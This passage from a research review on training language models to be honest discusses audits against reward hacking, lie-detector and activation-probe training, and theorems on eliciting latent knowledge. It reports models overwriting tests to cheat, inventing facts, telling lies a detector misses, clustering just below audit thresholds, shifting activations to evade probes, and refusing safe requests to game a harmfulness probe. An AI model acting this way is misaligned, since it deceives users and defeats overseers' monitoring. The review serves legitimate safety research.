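| Every pass | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | every pass |
| Every pass | −2.5 | 0.0% | every pass |

Random audits failed even with the stronger penalty, because hacks in unaudited groups kept earning full rewards. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps, and it used fewer checks because the number of passing answers fell. Treating a caught hack as an ordinary failure did not always work, even when the trainer audited every pass, partly because an answer that solves the problem but also includes its own test function still earns the full reward, which reinforces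 including the function. After audits of random groups, 84–95% of answers still included such a function, compared with less than 0.4% when the trainer started with the groups that had the fewest passes.

On Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared their low-pass design with random audits that used the formula above to set the penalty. They did not divide by the standard deviation in those runs, to give the formula its best chance. Both designs reduced hacking to below 1%, but models trained with the formula solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with the low-pass design. A full audit came within about two points of the low-pass design, which used 28% as many strong checks. A correction proposed by Sakib and co-authors also matches a full audit on average, but models trained with it solved 8.0 to 11.5 points fewer problems than models trained with the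 low-pass design. Since these corrections all aim at the same average update as a full audit, the losses seem to come from noise and from which groups the audits happened to cover.

The audit budget also matters. On LeetCode, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first worked when the trainer audited 20% of passes. It failed when the trainer audited 10%, and hacking ended above 40%. Raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 at the 10% audit rate suppressed hacking for only about 15 steps. Hacking then rose to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% soon after training resumed.

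Li and colleagues could often predict which designs would succeed by calculating whether each design's first update would push the model towards or away from hacks. The direction of the push gave the right prediction for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded predictions beforehand. The size of the push was less informative, and a rule designed to make it larger worked worse in training.

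These experiments cover only two tasks and models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. They also assume that the strong check is never wrong, like the video review in the football example.

### Frequent audits or severe penalties

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) test audits of a less reliable reward, the score of a reward model that imitates a stronger one. They first show what models learn without audits. Neither of their two reward models could verify facts. One, built on a Qwen model, scored confident details above admissions of uncertainty. The other, built on a Llama model, gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up.

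Models trained against the Qwen-based scorer invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests. Models trained against the Llama-based scorer did so in only 17–30% of tests, but left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Both results are bad for honesty, though the second would look like a success in a test for invented facts alone.

Wang and colleagues then audited random answers during training against the Qwen-based scorer. An audited answer received the stronger model's score, minus a fine if the weaker model had overrated it by too much. They varied the audit probability and the fine rate but kept their product constant, so the theory of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti predicts equal deterrence across these settings. Judges compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

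| Chance of an audit | Rate of the fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with mild fines worked better than rare audits with severe fines, which did little better than no audits. Training responds only to the rewards it samples, so a few heavily fined answers dominate some updates while most updates contain no fine. The lowest value that any answer received was −28.7 with 2% audits and −7.5 with 20% audits. The result agrees with the LeetCode finding that heavy penalties failed at low budgets, but it comes from models with only 1 to 2 billion parameters and judges that rated overall quality instead of honesty.

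Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the Qwen-based scorer rated it much higher than the Llama-based one did. These worked about as well per audit as random ones. Li and colleagues found a large advantage for targeting, but they chose groups by how strongly training would reinforce an uncaught hack, not by how suspicious an answer looked, so the two results don't contradict each other.

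A targeted rule also gives the model a threshold to stay below. Tax authorities see people report incomes just below the level that triggers a higher rate, and Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the gap between the two scorers. Under targeted audits, they found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The uncertainty range for the difference narrowly includes zero, so this is only a first sign that training can teach a model to avoid audits.

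## Training against a lie detector or an internal probe

A trainer can also use a lie detector to choose which answers to audit. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, study a trainer with two kinds of grader. Cheap graders prefer a plausible lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie. Expert graders notice the lie but are too expensive to check every answer. The trainer pays experts to label a small sample, builds a detector from those labels, and then sends the experts only the answers the detector flags.

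With a detector, the same number of expert checks can catch many more lies. Suppose a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies and the trainer can afford 18,000 expert checks. Random checks would catch 15% of the lies. In an example based on Cundy and Gleave's figures, the trainer could instead spend 3,000 checks building a detector that flags 80% of lies and 5% of honest answers. The remaining 15,000 checks would cover every flagged answer, so the experts would catch 80% of the lies.

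A model trained against a lie detector could become honest, or it could learn to tell only the lies the detector misses, which is concealment. Cundy and Gleave tested when each outcome occurs.

### The lie detector experiment

Cundy and Gleave's dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 examples. Each consists of some facts given to an assistant, a user's question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, the assistant is an app that accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the prompt. The model has just read those facts, so a contradiction is more likely to be a lie than an honest mistake.

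The detector is a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, built from 5% of the examples. Cundy and Gleave varied its threshold to give true positive rates from about 35% to 99.8%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging more than 10% of truthful answers.

In the preference data, a missed lie is worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1. A simulated grader compares the two answers to each question and prefers the lie with probability

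exp(*L*) / [exp(*L*) + exp(1)],

where *L* is the value of the lie. The grader therefore prefers a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, which doesn't match their formula. A follow-up from the same group, by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, gives 12%.

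Cundy and Gleave trained models on these preferences in two ways. With DPO, they trained the model directly on the labelled pairs. With GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the preferences, then trained the language model on the reward model's scores for its own answers. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
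|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

When the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%, GRPO models deceived users in more than 85% of their answers. The exact threshold is uncertain, since an appendix to the same paper gives a figure nearer 60%. DPO models became gradually more deceptive as the detector got worse, but their deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

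### Why catching most lies may not be enough

If the detector caught every kind of lie at the same rate *t*, a lie would earn on average

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

Cundy and Gleave use this expression for a model that cannot adapt to the detector. Telling the truth has a payoff of 1, so lying would have a higher expected payoff only if *t* were below one third. They do not report this threshold, which is calculated from their payoffs, and the one they observed is about twice as high.

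The difference arises because the true positive rate is measured on the lies in the dataset, while the reward depends on the lies the model learns to tell. At a rate of 57%, a lie from the dataset would earn 0.29 on average. After training against that detector, almost all of the model's answers scored below the threshold, so its lies earned close to 2.

This makes the honest models harder to explain. Suppose the reference model lies in 20% of its answers, the detector misses only one lie in a hundred, and β is 0.1, the value Cundy and Gleave normally used. If the reward model reproduced the payoffs exactly and training found the best response, 98% of the final answers would be missed lies. A missed lie earns 1 more than the truth, and with β at 0.1 that difference multiplies the odds of a missed lie relative to a truthful answer by exp(10), or about 22,000.

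The reward model, however, has to learn from examples which lies the detector misses. The preference data contain 58,500 pairs. About 25,000 of the lies go undetected at a true positive rate of 57%, compared with about 2,900 at 95%. The payoffs still reward undetected lies, but a reward model that can't distinguish them from caught ones will give both the same low score, and training will then favour the truth. Cundy and Gleave offer this explanation for the honesty of models trained with accurate detectors.

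Cundy and Gleave tested the explanation with a more accurate reward model, trained on the payoffs themselves instead of noisy preferences. It made the language model less honest: GRPO produced honest models only when the true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. As the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of lies the detector missed that the more accurate reward model recognised rose from about 35% to about 55%, and the share of deceptive answers rose from about 25% to about 90%. They doubt that better recognition can explain the whole increase in deception. Part of the rest may come from the low β, which turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour.

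### Exploration and the KL penalty

GRPO and DPO used the same preferences, so the difference between them comes from how they used them. In the GRPO runs, the model wrote about 150,000 answers and received a score for each, while DPO training gave the models no scores for their own answers.

A model that simply copied the graders' preferences would lie 73% of the time if the detector caught no lies and 12% of the time if it caught all of them, with the rate falling linearly in between. At a true positive rate of 82%, such a model would lie 23% of the time, while the DPO model in the table lied 15% of the time. DPO models stayed much closer to these predicted rates than GRPO models did. The DPO models seem to have learned how often graders preferred lies, but not which lies the detector would miss.

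The strength of the KL penalty, β, mattered most when the detector missed more lies. With a true positive rate of about 68% and β below 0.05, about 90% of the GRPO models' answers were undetected lies. As β increased, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero. With a true positive rate of about 91%, β made much less difference. DPO models trained with a detector of that quality lied in less than 10% of answers at every value of β tested.

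These results are a reason to keep the KL penalty when rewarding honesty, even if trainers drop it for mathematics and code. But the penalty only keeps a model near its starting point, so it helps only if the model was reasonably honest to begin with. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two possible causes of deception after training: the reward model's preference for lies that the detector misses, and how often the reference model already told such lies. Both predicted more deception, and the strength of the two effects did not differ significantly in 12 of 14 sets of experiments.

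### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave worried that larger reward models would need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the method on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence from the reference model near 0.15, because a fixed β allows models of different sizes to move different distances from it.

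When the detector's true positive rate was 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Larger reward models showed a stronger preference for missed lies when the true positive rate was 80% or lower, but larger reference models lied less to begin with, which outweighed this effect. The trend therefore depends partly on the KL limit and may not hold if training lets models move further from the reference model.

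Even 14% is a high rate of undetected lies for a detector that catches 99% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted undetected lies with a fixed threshold that flags only answers the probe scores as almost certainly deceptive, so the stricter detector used in training would have caught some of them. Similarly, many answers from Cundy and Gleave's deceptive model passed the detector but still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

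False alarms became the main problem when detectors were used on different data from what they were trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to deceive, and then used them on DolusChat. For Qwen models, a true positive rate of 90% came with a false positive rate above 30%. Detectors trained on other models' answers also transferred poorly to the answers of the model being trained. At high true positive rates, they flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers.

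If experts check every flagged answer, false positives waste the experts' time but don't lower the reward for honesty. A cheaper version of the method drops the experts and gives every flagged answer −1. With a false positive rate of *f*, a truthful answer then earns 1 − 2*f* on average. At the worst rates Hollinsworth and colleagues report for this version, about 50% false positives with 99% true positives, a truthful answer would earn 0 and a typical lie −0.97. Honesty still earns more, which fits their finding that this version produced no more deception than the original. In Cundy and Gleave's earlier trial, however, deception increased again at true positive rates above 90%, possibly because the reward model learned more about the detector from the falsely flagged answers.

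### Changing the answer or changing the activations

In these experiments, the detector read the original model's activations even when a trained model had written the answer, so training could lower the detector's score only by changing the text. If the probe reads the model being trained, training can also change the activations. Training against visible reasoning carries a similar risk. Baker and co-authors found in 2025 that penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them.

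Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects mathematically. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and let *s*(*y*) be the probe's score for it, with a high score indicating bad behaviour. The gradient of the average score with respect to the model's weights is

E[*s*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)] + E[∇*s*(*y*)].

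When training reduces the score, the first term makes high-scoring answers less likely, and the second changes the activations the model produces while writing a given answer. If the trainer treats the score as a fixed number, as with an ordinary reward, the second term disappears. The activations can still shift as a side effect of learning to write different answers, but training no longer pushes them directly towards a lower score. To rule out that side effect too, the trainer can read the activations from a frozen copy of the model.

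Fel and colleagues compared these options on a number puzzle where the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary GRPO raised the cheating rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, with or without the second term, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. When gradients passed through the probe, its accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. In the other versions, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

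The improvement extended to chess puzzles not seen in training. The original model opened the forbidden file in 30% of those puzzles, while models trained with any version of the probe penalty did so in at most 0.4%. A trainer who looked only at behaviour would have had no reason to avoid the version that ruined the probe.

A second experiment used probes to discourage harmful answers. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how well the original probe still distinguishes harmful from safe answers.

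| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Probe penalty, with gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward read from the model in training | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Reward read from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The methods in the table differ in more than their gradients, so Fel and colleagues also added a gradient through the probe to a method that had none. The original probe's AUROC then dropped by 0.15 to 0.67 on Mistral and by 0.10 to 0.74 on a Llama model. Each result comes from a single run, but all are in the same direction.

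Reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model protected the probe, but the model being trained still gamed it. It refused more safe requests, and after long training it produced moralising passages or repeated refusals that scored as harmless. Using a frozen copy also loses part of the appeal of probes, because it measures how the old model reacts to a text, which may not match what the new model represented while writing it. A lie detector's score would therefore depend on the old model's beliefs.

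DPO also keeps gradients away from the probe if the trainer uses the probe only to rank answers. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on Gemma-3-1B, a small model that gave toxic replies to 23% of hostile comments. They compared probes with a classifier that reads only the text. They then tested probes kept out of training, and new probes fitted afterwards, on the trained models.

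| Source of the rankings | Toxic replies | AUROC of unused probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ranking answers by probe preserved more of the information that probes read than ranking them by text did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model must keep representing toxicity to learn the probe's rankings. Their evidence is limited, since each result comes from one run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. When they instead used the probe as a penalty, passing gradients through it during ordinary fine-tuning on toxic text, toxic replies fell only from 38% to 35%. The training probe's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.97 without the penalty.

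### An ordinary penalty can also shift activations

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that blocking gradients through the probe is not always enough to prevent cheating. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests, and reduced the reward when a probe flagged an answer. Most runs still ended in cheating. Models first exploited mistakes that the probe already made, and then their activations shifted, which lowered the probe's score further.

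This seems to conflict with Fel and colleagues' results, in which the original probe stayed fairly accurate when its score was used as an ordinary reward. One possible reason is that their penalty nearly eliminated cheating within ten updates. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the activations shifted only after cheating had become common, when there were many more cheating answers for training to reinforce. The two papers also measure different things. Wong and colleagues track how far the probe's scores fall, while Fel and colleagues test whether the probe can still classify answers correctly. If all scores fall by similar amounts, the probe can still rank answers well, and a new threshold restores most of its accuracy.

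The probe's design may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite experiments by Gupta and Jenner in which probes that use attention, or that take the highest score in an answer, resisted evasion better than simple linear ones. But the probe that failed in Wong and colleagues' experiments already used attention and took maximum values, so a better architecture isn't enough.

### Refitting the probe

If training has changed how a model represents deception, the trainer can fit a new probe. On the number puzzle, this restored accuracy to 0.97–0.98 in every version, including the one where the original probe had dropped to 0.57. On harmful answers, 400 updates with gradients through the probe reduced the original probe's AUROC to 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87, which shows that the information had remained in the model. Bottman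 and Oblomkov found the same, as their probe could still rank true and false claims after training had taught the models to bluff.

The trainer can also refit the probe throughout training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with updated ones and concludes that updated probes can improve behaviour while leaving the model open to monitoring. The method reliably made the model lie less. When Fel and colleagues repeated it for harmful answers, the original probe failed even when the training probe was kept up to date, but a new probe still worked. A trainer who uses this method should not expect the original probe to work on the finished model.

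Constantly refitting the probe may also have limits. Fel and colleagues simulated a small network in which the trainer repeatedly found and removed the direction that encoded an unwanted feature. When removals were at least 20 steps apart, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could read. When they were 10 or fewer steps apart, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe could recover the feature almost perfectly, and the network still used it. Removing a direction is more drastic than penalising it, and the simulation had only one unwanted feature, so this may not happen in language models. But the simulation does show that when a linear probe fails to find a feature, this is weak evidence that the model has stopped using it.

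Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five levels of monitoring. A trainer can reuse the original probe, refit it, fit a nonlinear probe, read another layer or use a separate model. Each level widens the search for the information, but the last does not test whether the trained model itself contains it.

Refitting a lie detector also requires new examples of lies. Fel and colleagues tested their probes on fixed sets of existing answers, including the original model's attempts at the number puzzle. Success on these answers shows that the trained model still represents the difference between old examples of cheating and honest work, but not that the probe would recognise a new kind of cheating that appeared in training. To refit a lie detector, the trainer would need to know which of the trained model's own answers are lies, and won't have those examples if the model conceals its lies well.

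### Random errors and predictable ones

Wong and colleagues also tested what happens when a model can't learn a monitor's mistakes. They created artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. These monitors come close to the fixed catch rate in the formula 2 − 3*t*, because every way of cheating is equally likely to be caught.

In the programming task, a successful cheat earns 3.5 and a flagged answer loses 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average, allowing for a success rate of about 35% and for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, honesty earns more when the monitor is more than about 83% accurate.

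Artificial monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Cheating should still be worthwhile against the 70% monitor, so this comparison is stronger evidence that the real monitors held up badly than that random errors work well. A trainer can't make a real detector's errors random on demand, but can choose between detectors by testing how well they hold up during a training run, as well as how they score beforehand.

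A judge's score before training can mislead. Four language models used as judges performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during it. Holding a judge out of training gave little protection against shared weaknesses. In three runs where the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against fell by 30–34%. A trainer who keeps one honesty signal for the final test should therefore choose one that works differently from the signals used in training.

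Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Stronger penalties reduced it but shifted the activations more. At the highest setting, where the penalty rose with the probe's score and carried twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs ended with models whose answers were almost all wrong.

Wong and colleagues also tried discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them. This gives the model no reward for lowering the probe's score on a flagged answer, and its activations did not shift. Some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had never been able to detect. Discarding flagged answers therefore keeps the probe usable for later monitoring, but the trainer needs another way to find the cheating that the probe misses.

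Making the problems easier reduced cheating even without a monitor. All the runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on an easier set. Honest attempts succeed more often on easy problems, so training has more honest answers to reinforce. Bottman and Oblomkov found the same for bluffing, where the reward that kept one model honest depended on how often its honest attempts succeeded.

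### Probes against invented facts

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a model presents as fact. Their system reads Gemma-3-12B's activations as the model writes, finds factual claims and estimates which are false. It then prompts the model to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are the main part of the reward. Prasad and colleagues trained the probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma model.

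The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly by checking and correcting the text as the model wrote it. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The original model reduced hallucinations by about 31% when it used the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections.

The smaller improvement in the model itself does not seem to come from making fewer claims, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. The reward probes selected good corrections equally well whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy, so there was no sign that training had undermined them. Prasad and colleagues caution that this could change with more training. The probes' main advantage was cost. Scoring answers for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared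 with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

The target is truthfulness as Gemini judges it, so a model could satisfy the probes by learning more facts or by becoming more cautious about claims it doubts. Rewarding retractions gives the model a reason to admit error, which is closer to honesty. But a retraction shows only that the model withdrew a claim when asked about it, not that it believed the claim when it made it.

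Wong and colleagues had much less success using a probe to stop a model from inventing facts. They asked Qwen3-4B to write short biographies and rewarded it for the number of facts, the share that were true and the overall quality. The model learned to add false details because the extra facts raised its reward more than the errors lowered it. A simple penalty based on the probe had no effect, and an improved version reduced the problem only slightly. The probe caught 68% of false answers in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to invent details. Using a more capable language model as the judge, with a lower threshold for flagging answers, stopped the behaviour completely.

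The two experiments used different models, probes and tasks, so they don't isolate why the results differed, but the rewards suggest one reason. Prasad and colleagues rewarded the model for repairing false claims and gave no extra reward for making more claims. In the biography task, each invented detail that the probe missed still earned a reward, so the probe and the rest of the reward pushed the model in opposite directions.

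## Why feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty

In most experiments so far, the researchers could find out whether an answer was true, even if the grader or detector used in training could not. But trainers will often want honest answers to questions that nobody can check, such as whether a program too complex for any engineer to follow contains a hidden flaw. They can reward a model for correct answers only on questions they can check, and hope that it treats the others the same way.

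Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is whatever a system knows that the people questioning it cannot observe, and eliciting it means training the system to report it.

### Two policies that fit the same data

In the main example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A part of the system called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out actions that lead to footage they like. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. They might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, and in either case the footage would look perfect.

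The predictor can forecast that footage correctly only if its computations reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, to read those computations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The training examples come from a weaker AI running the vault. People can understand this AI's actions, so they can label every answer correctly.

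Two different reporters would get a perfect score on these examples. One translates the predictor's information into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer. The post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* has a formula for the answer that an ideal human observer would give:

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*)).

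Here *q* is the question, *ω* is the footage, *s* is a possible state of the world and *O*(*s*) is the footage that state would produce. The observer works out how likely each state is, given the footage, and puts the result into words. The formula uses no other information the predictor has. If a thief has taken the diamond but the footage still shows it, the first reporter answers "no" and the second answers "yes".

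The second reporter predicts the evaluator's judgement and reports that. The evaluator here is a person, but it could also be a reward model or a panel of judges. If the evaluator makes even a few predictable mistakes in the training data, this policy scores higher than the honest one because it reproduces them.

Trainers could look for examples where the two policies give different answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that one person could tamper with the vault and label the result, while an observer sees only the actions and the footage. If the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities, the person who tampered knows which one they exploited, but the observer may not think of it. A reporter that predicts the observer would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter that predicts an observer thorough enough to check for all hundred would still get a perfect score. It would fail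 only on tampering that no person could understand. Giving people AI assistants would let them label harder cases, but a reporter could then learn to predict what people with assistants would conclude.

### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues prove three theorems about this problem. Theorem 4.1 shows when a trainer who rewards truth is also rewarding honesty. It applies to questions that someone with the agent's observations and a perfect understanding of the situation could answer with certainty. The agent must also be robustly capable, meaning that it acts optimally however its environment changes. In their example, an agent uses a weather report to answer questions and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at zero. A robustly capable agent stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

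The proof builds on a theorem by Richens and Everitt. They showed that an agent this adaptable must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment, and that the model's errors shrink as the agent approaches optimal performance. Once the errors are small enough, the agent assigns the true answer a probability above one half. Its best guess is then always true, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

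Theorem 4.1 holds for almost all environments that meet two conditions. The best policy must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's answer must not affect anything else that influences its reward. The second condition fails if a persuasive answer convinces the grader. The agent must also respond almost perfectly to every possible change, which is much harder than doing well on a benchmark. The theorem is therefore best read as describing a limit that very capable systems might approach.

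### The bug that the engineer would miss

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the other two theorems with an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether programs are correct. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 short programs correctly. After training, the agent sees 100 harder programs, of which 20 contain a bug. One buggy program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, so it will fail in 2100. The engineer would notice 5 of the bugs and miss the other 15. The table compares two agents that can find every bug and predict all of the engineer's verdicts.

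| Policy | Agreement with the engineer in training | Bugs reported in harder programs | Correct verdicts on harder programs | Agreement with the engineer on harder programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 of 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Evaluator-predicting | 1,000 of 1,000 | 5 of 20 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

If the trainer adds the harder programs to the training set and keeps using the engineer's labels, the honest agent loses reward on 15 of them. Theorem 5.1 covers this case because the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, meaning that for some training question, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Since the reward depends on matching the verdict, every robustly capable agent will give the answer it expects the evaluator to accept. Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if all its answers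 are honest, so a single type of bug is enough to make it dishonest, even if it answers every other question truthfully.

Mistakes can be learnable even when they follow no pattern. Suppose the engineer misses 30% of bugs at random and never rejects a correct program. An agent that is certain of a bug expects that the engineer will probably find it, so it reports the bug. An agent that is 60% sure of a bug sees only a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance that the engineer will report one, so it does better by calling the program correct. With this engineer, the agent has an incentive to report a bug only when it is more than about 71% sure.

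Theorem 5.2 concerns the trainer who keeps to the 1,000 programs that the engineer labelled correctly. It has four premises:

- The agent earns a reward if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and nothing otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the conditions used in training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes under some other conditions.
- Training is indifferent between agents that act optimally under the training conditions, so it may produce any of them.

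Friedl and colleagues conclude that training may produce the evaluator-predicting agent instead of an honest one. To prove this, they compare two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. By the first two premises, the same policies are optimal for both goals during training. An agent that perfectly pursues the goal of matching the evaluator under all conditions therefore acts optimally in training, so by the fourth premise training may produce it. By the third premise, this agent gives answers it does not believe under some conditions.

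The argument concerns a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of the argument for any two goals that training cannot distinguish.

### How much the premises carry

The theorem shows only that training may produce the evaluator-predicting agent. It gives no probability, and it would hold even if this happened once in a million runs. Training is formally defined as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem is therefore about what developers can rule out, and much of its conclusion is already contained in the fourth premise. It adds a proof that even perfect feedback doesn't remove the risk if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere.

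Friedl and colleagues claim in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. This is stronger than what they prove, because it leaves out the indifference condition. A training method could use only behaviour and still reliably favour honest agents, because of where it starts or which solutions it finds first. The developers would need a reason to believe this, and the theorem does not rule one out.

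Theorem 5.1 doesn't depend on the indifference premise. It is probably the more pressing result for current training, because human graders and reward models make predictable mistakes. It also implies that a trainer may do better to leave out questions the evaluator often gets wrong, even though this makes the training set less like the questions the model will face later. In the example, including the harder programs turns a tie between the two policies into a clear advantage for the dishonest one.

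Christiano and colleagues doubt a further premise, that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. An honest reporter would have to search those points for the diamond and convert its position into one of the person's categories. That conversion is simple, but it could be far more complicated if the predictor's concepts were unlike any that people use.

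Dropping the premise of shared variables would not help the trainer, because an honest answer would be harder even to define. But the premise leaves out one of the main reasons for worry. When variables are shared, an honest agent only has to look up the value it believes, but otherwise it has to translate its beliefs into a person's terms. Christiano and colleagues fear that this may be harder to learn than predicting what the person would say.

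### Starting from a model that represents the truth

Under the formal definition, an indifferent training method could produce either agent from any starting model. GRPO does not fit this definition, because it leaves a model unchanged when every answer in a group earns the same reward. An already honest model that answered every training question correctly would therefore stay as it was, and a KL penalty would also hold it there. But a model that started with the evaluator-predicting policy would stay as it was too, so the result would depend on what the model learned earlier, mostly from predicting text written by people.

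That text contains both facts and people's opinions about them, so a pretrained model could have learned to represent either. Some evidence suggests that it represents the facts separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels and instead searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On one task, chosen because pretrained models are much better at it than people, five annotators were 60% accurate. The method was 80% accurate, the same as training on the correct labels. A model that could only predict what people would say should have done about as badly as the annotators. Giving the model the annotators' labels as examples also produced worse results than the method did.

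The method works only for concepts that already stand out to the model. In one test, the researchers decided to prefer any poem that contained the word "sun" and asked the model which poems were better. The method failed because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem could have revealed this preference. Truth is a much more natural concept than a preference for poems containing "sun", but the method might still pick out another natural concept instead.

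Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested that competition on pretrained Llama models. They compared methods that use no labels with methods that learn from labels on easy questions. In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the researchers added a distracting feature to one solution at random. When that feature was a statement that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2.

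The most damaging distraction was somebody's opinion, which a policy that predicts its evaluator also tracks. In another experiment, the model judged statements that a fact-checking website had rated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method they tried was reliable. They tested prompts and probes, not models trained with an honesty reward, but their results show that even when a pretrained model has knowledge of the truth, training is not guaranteed to find that knowledge.

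### Whether honesty is simpler

Training may also favour honesty if the honest policy is simpler. According to the post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect to find a way to make sufficiently capable models generalise honestly. Answering as well as it can seems a natural rule for a model to learn, and it doesn't require a detailed model of human errors. But a model that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that ability to predict an evaluator, while answering honestly might require new machinery to translate its own knowledge into language.

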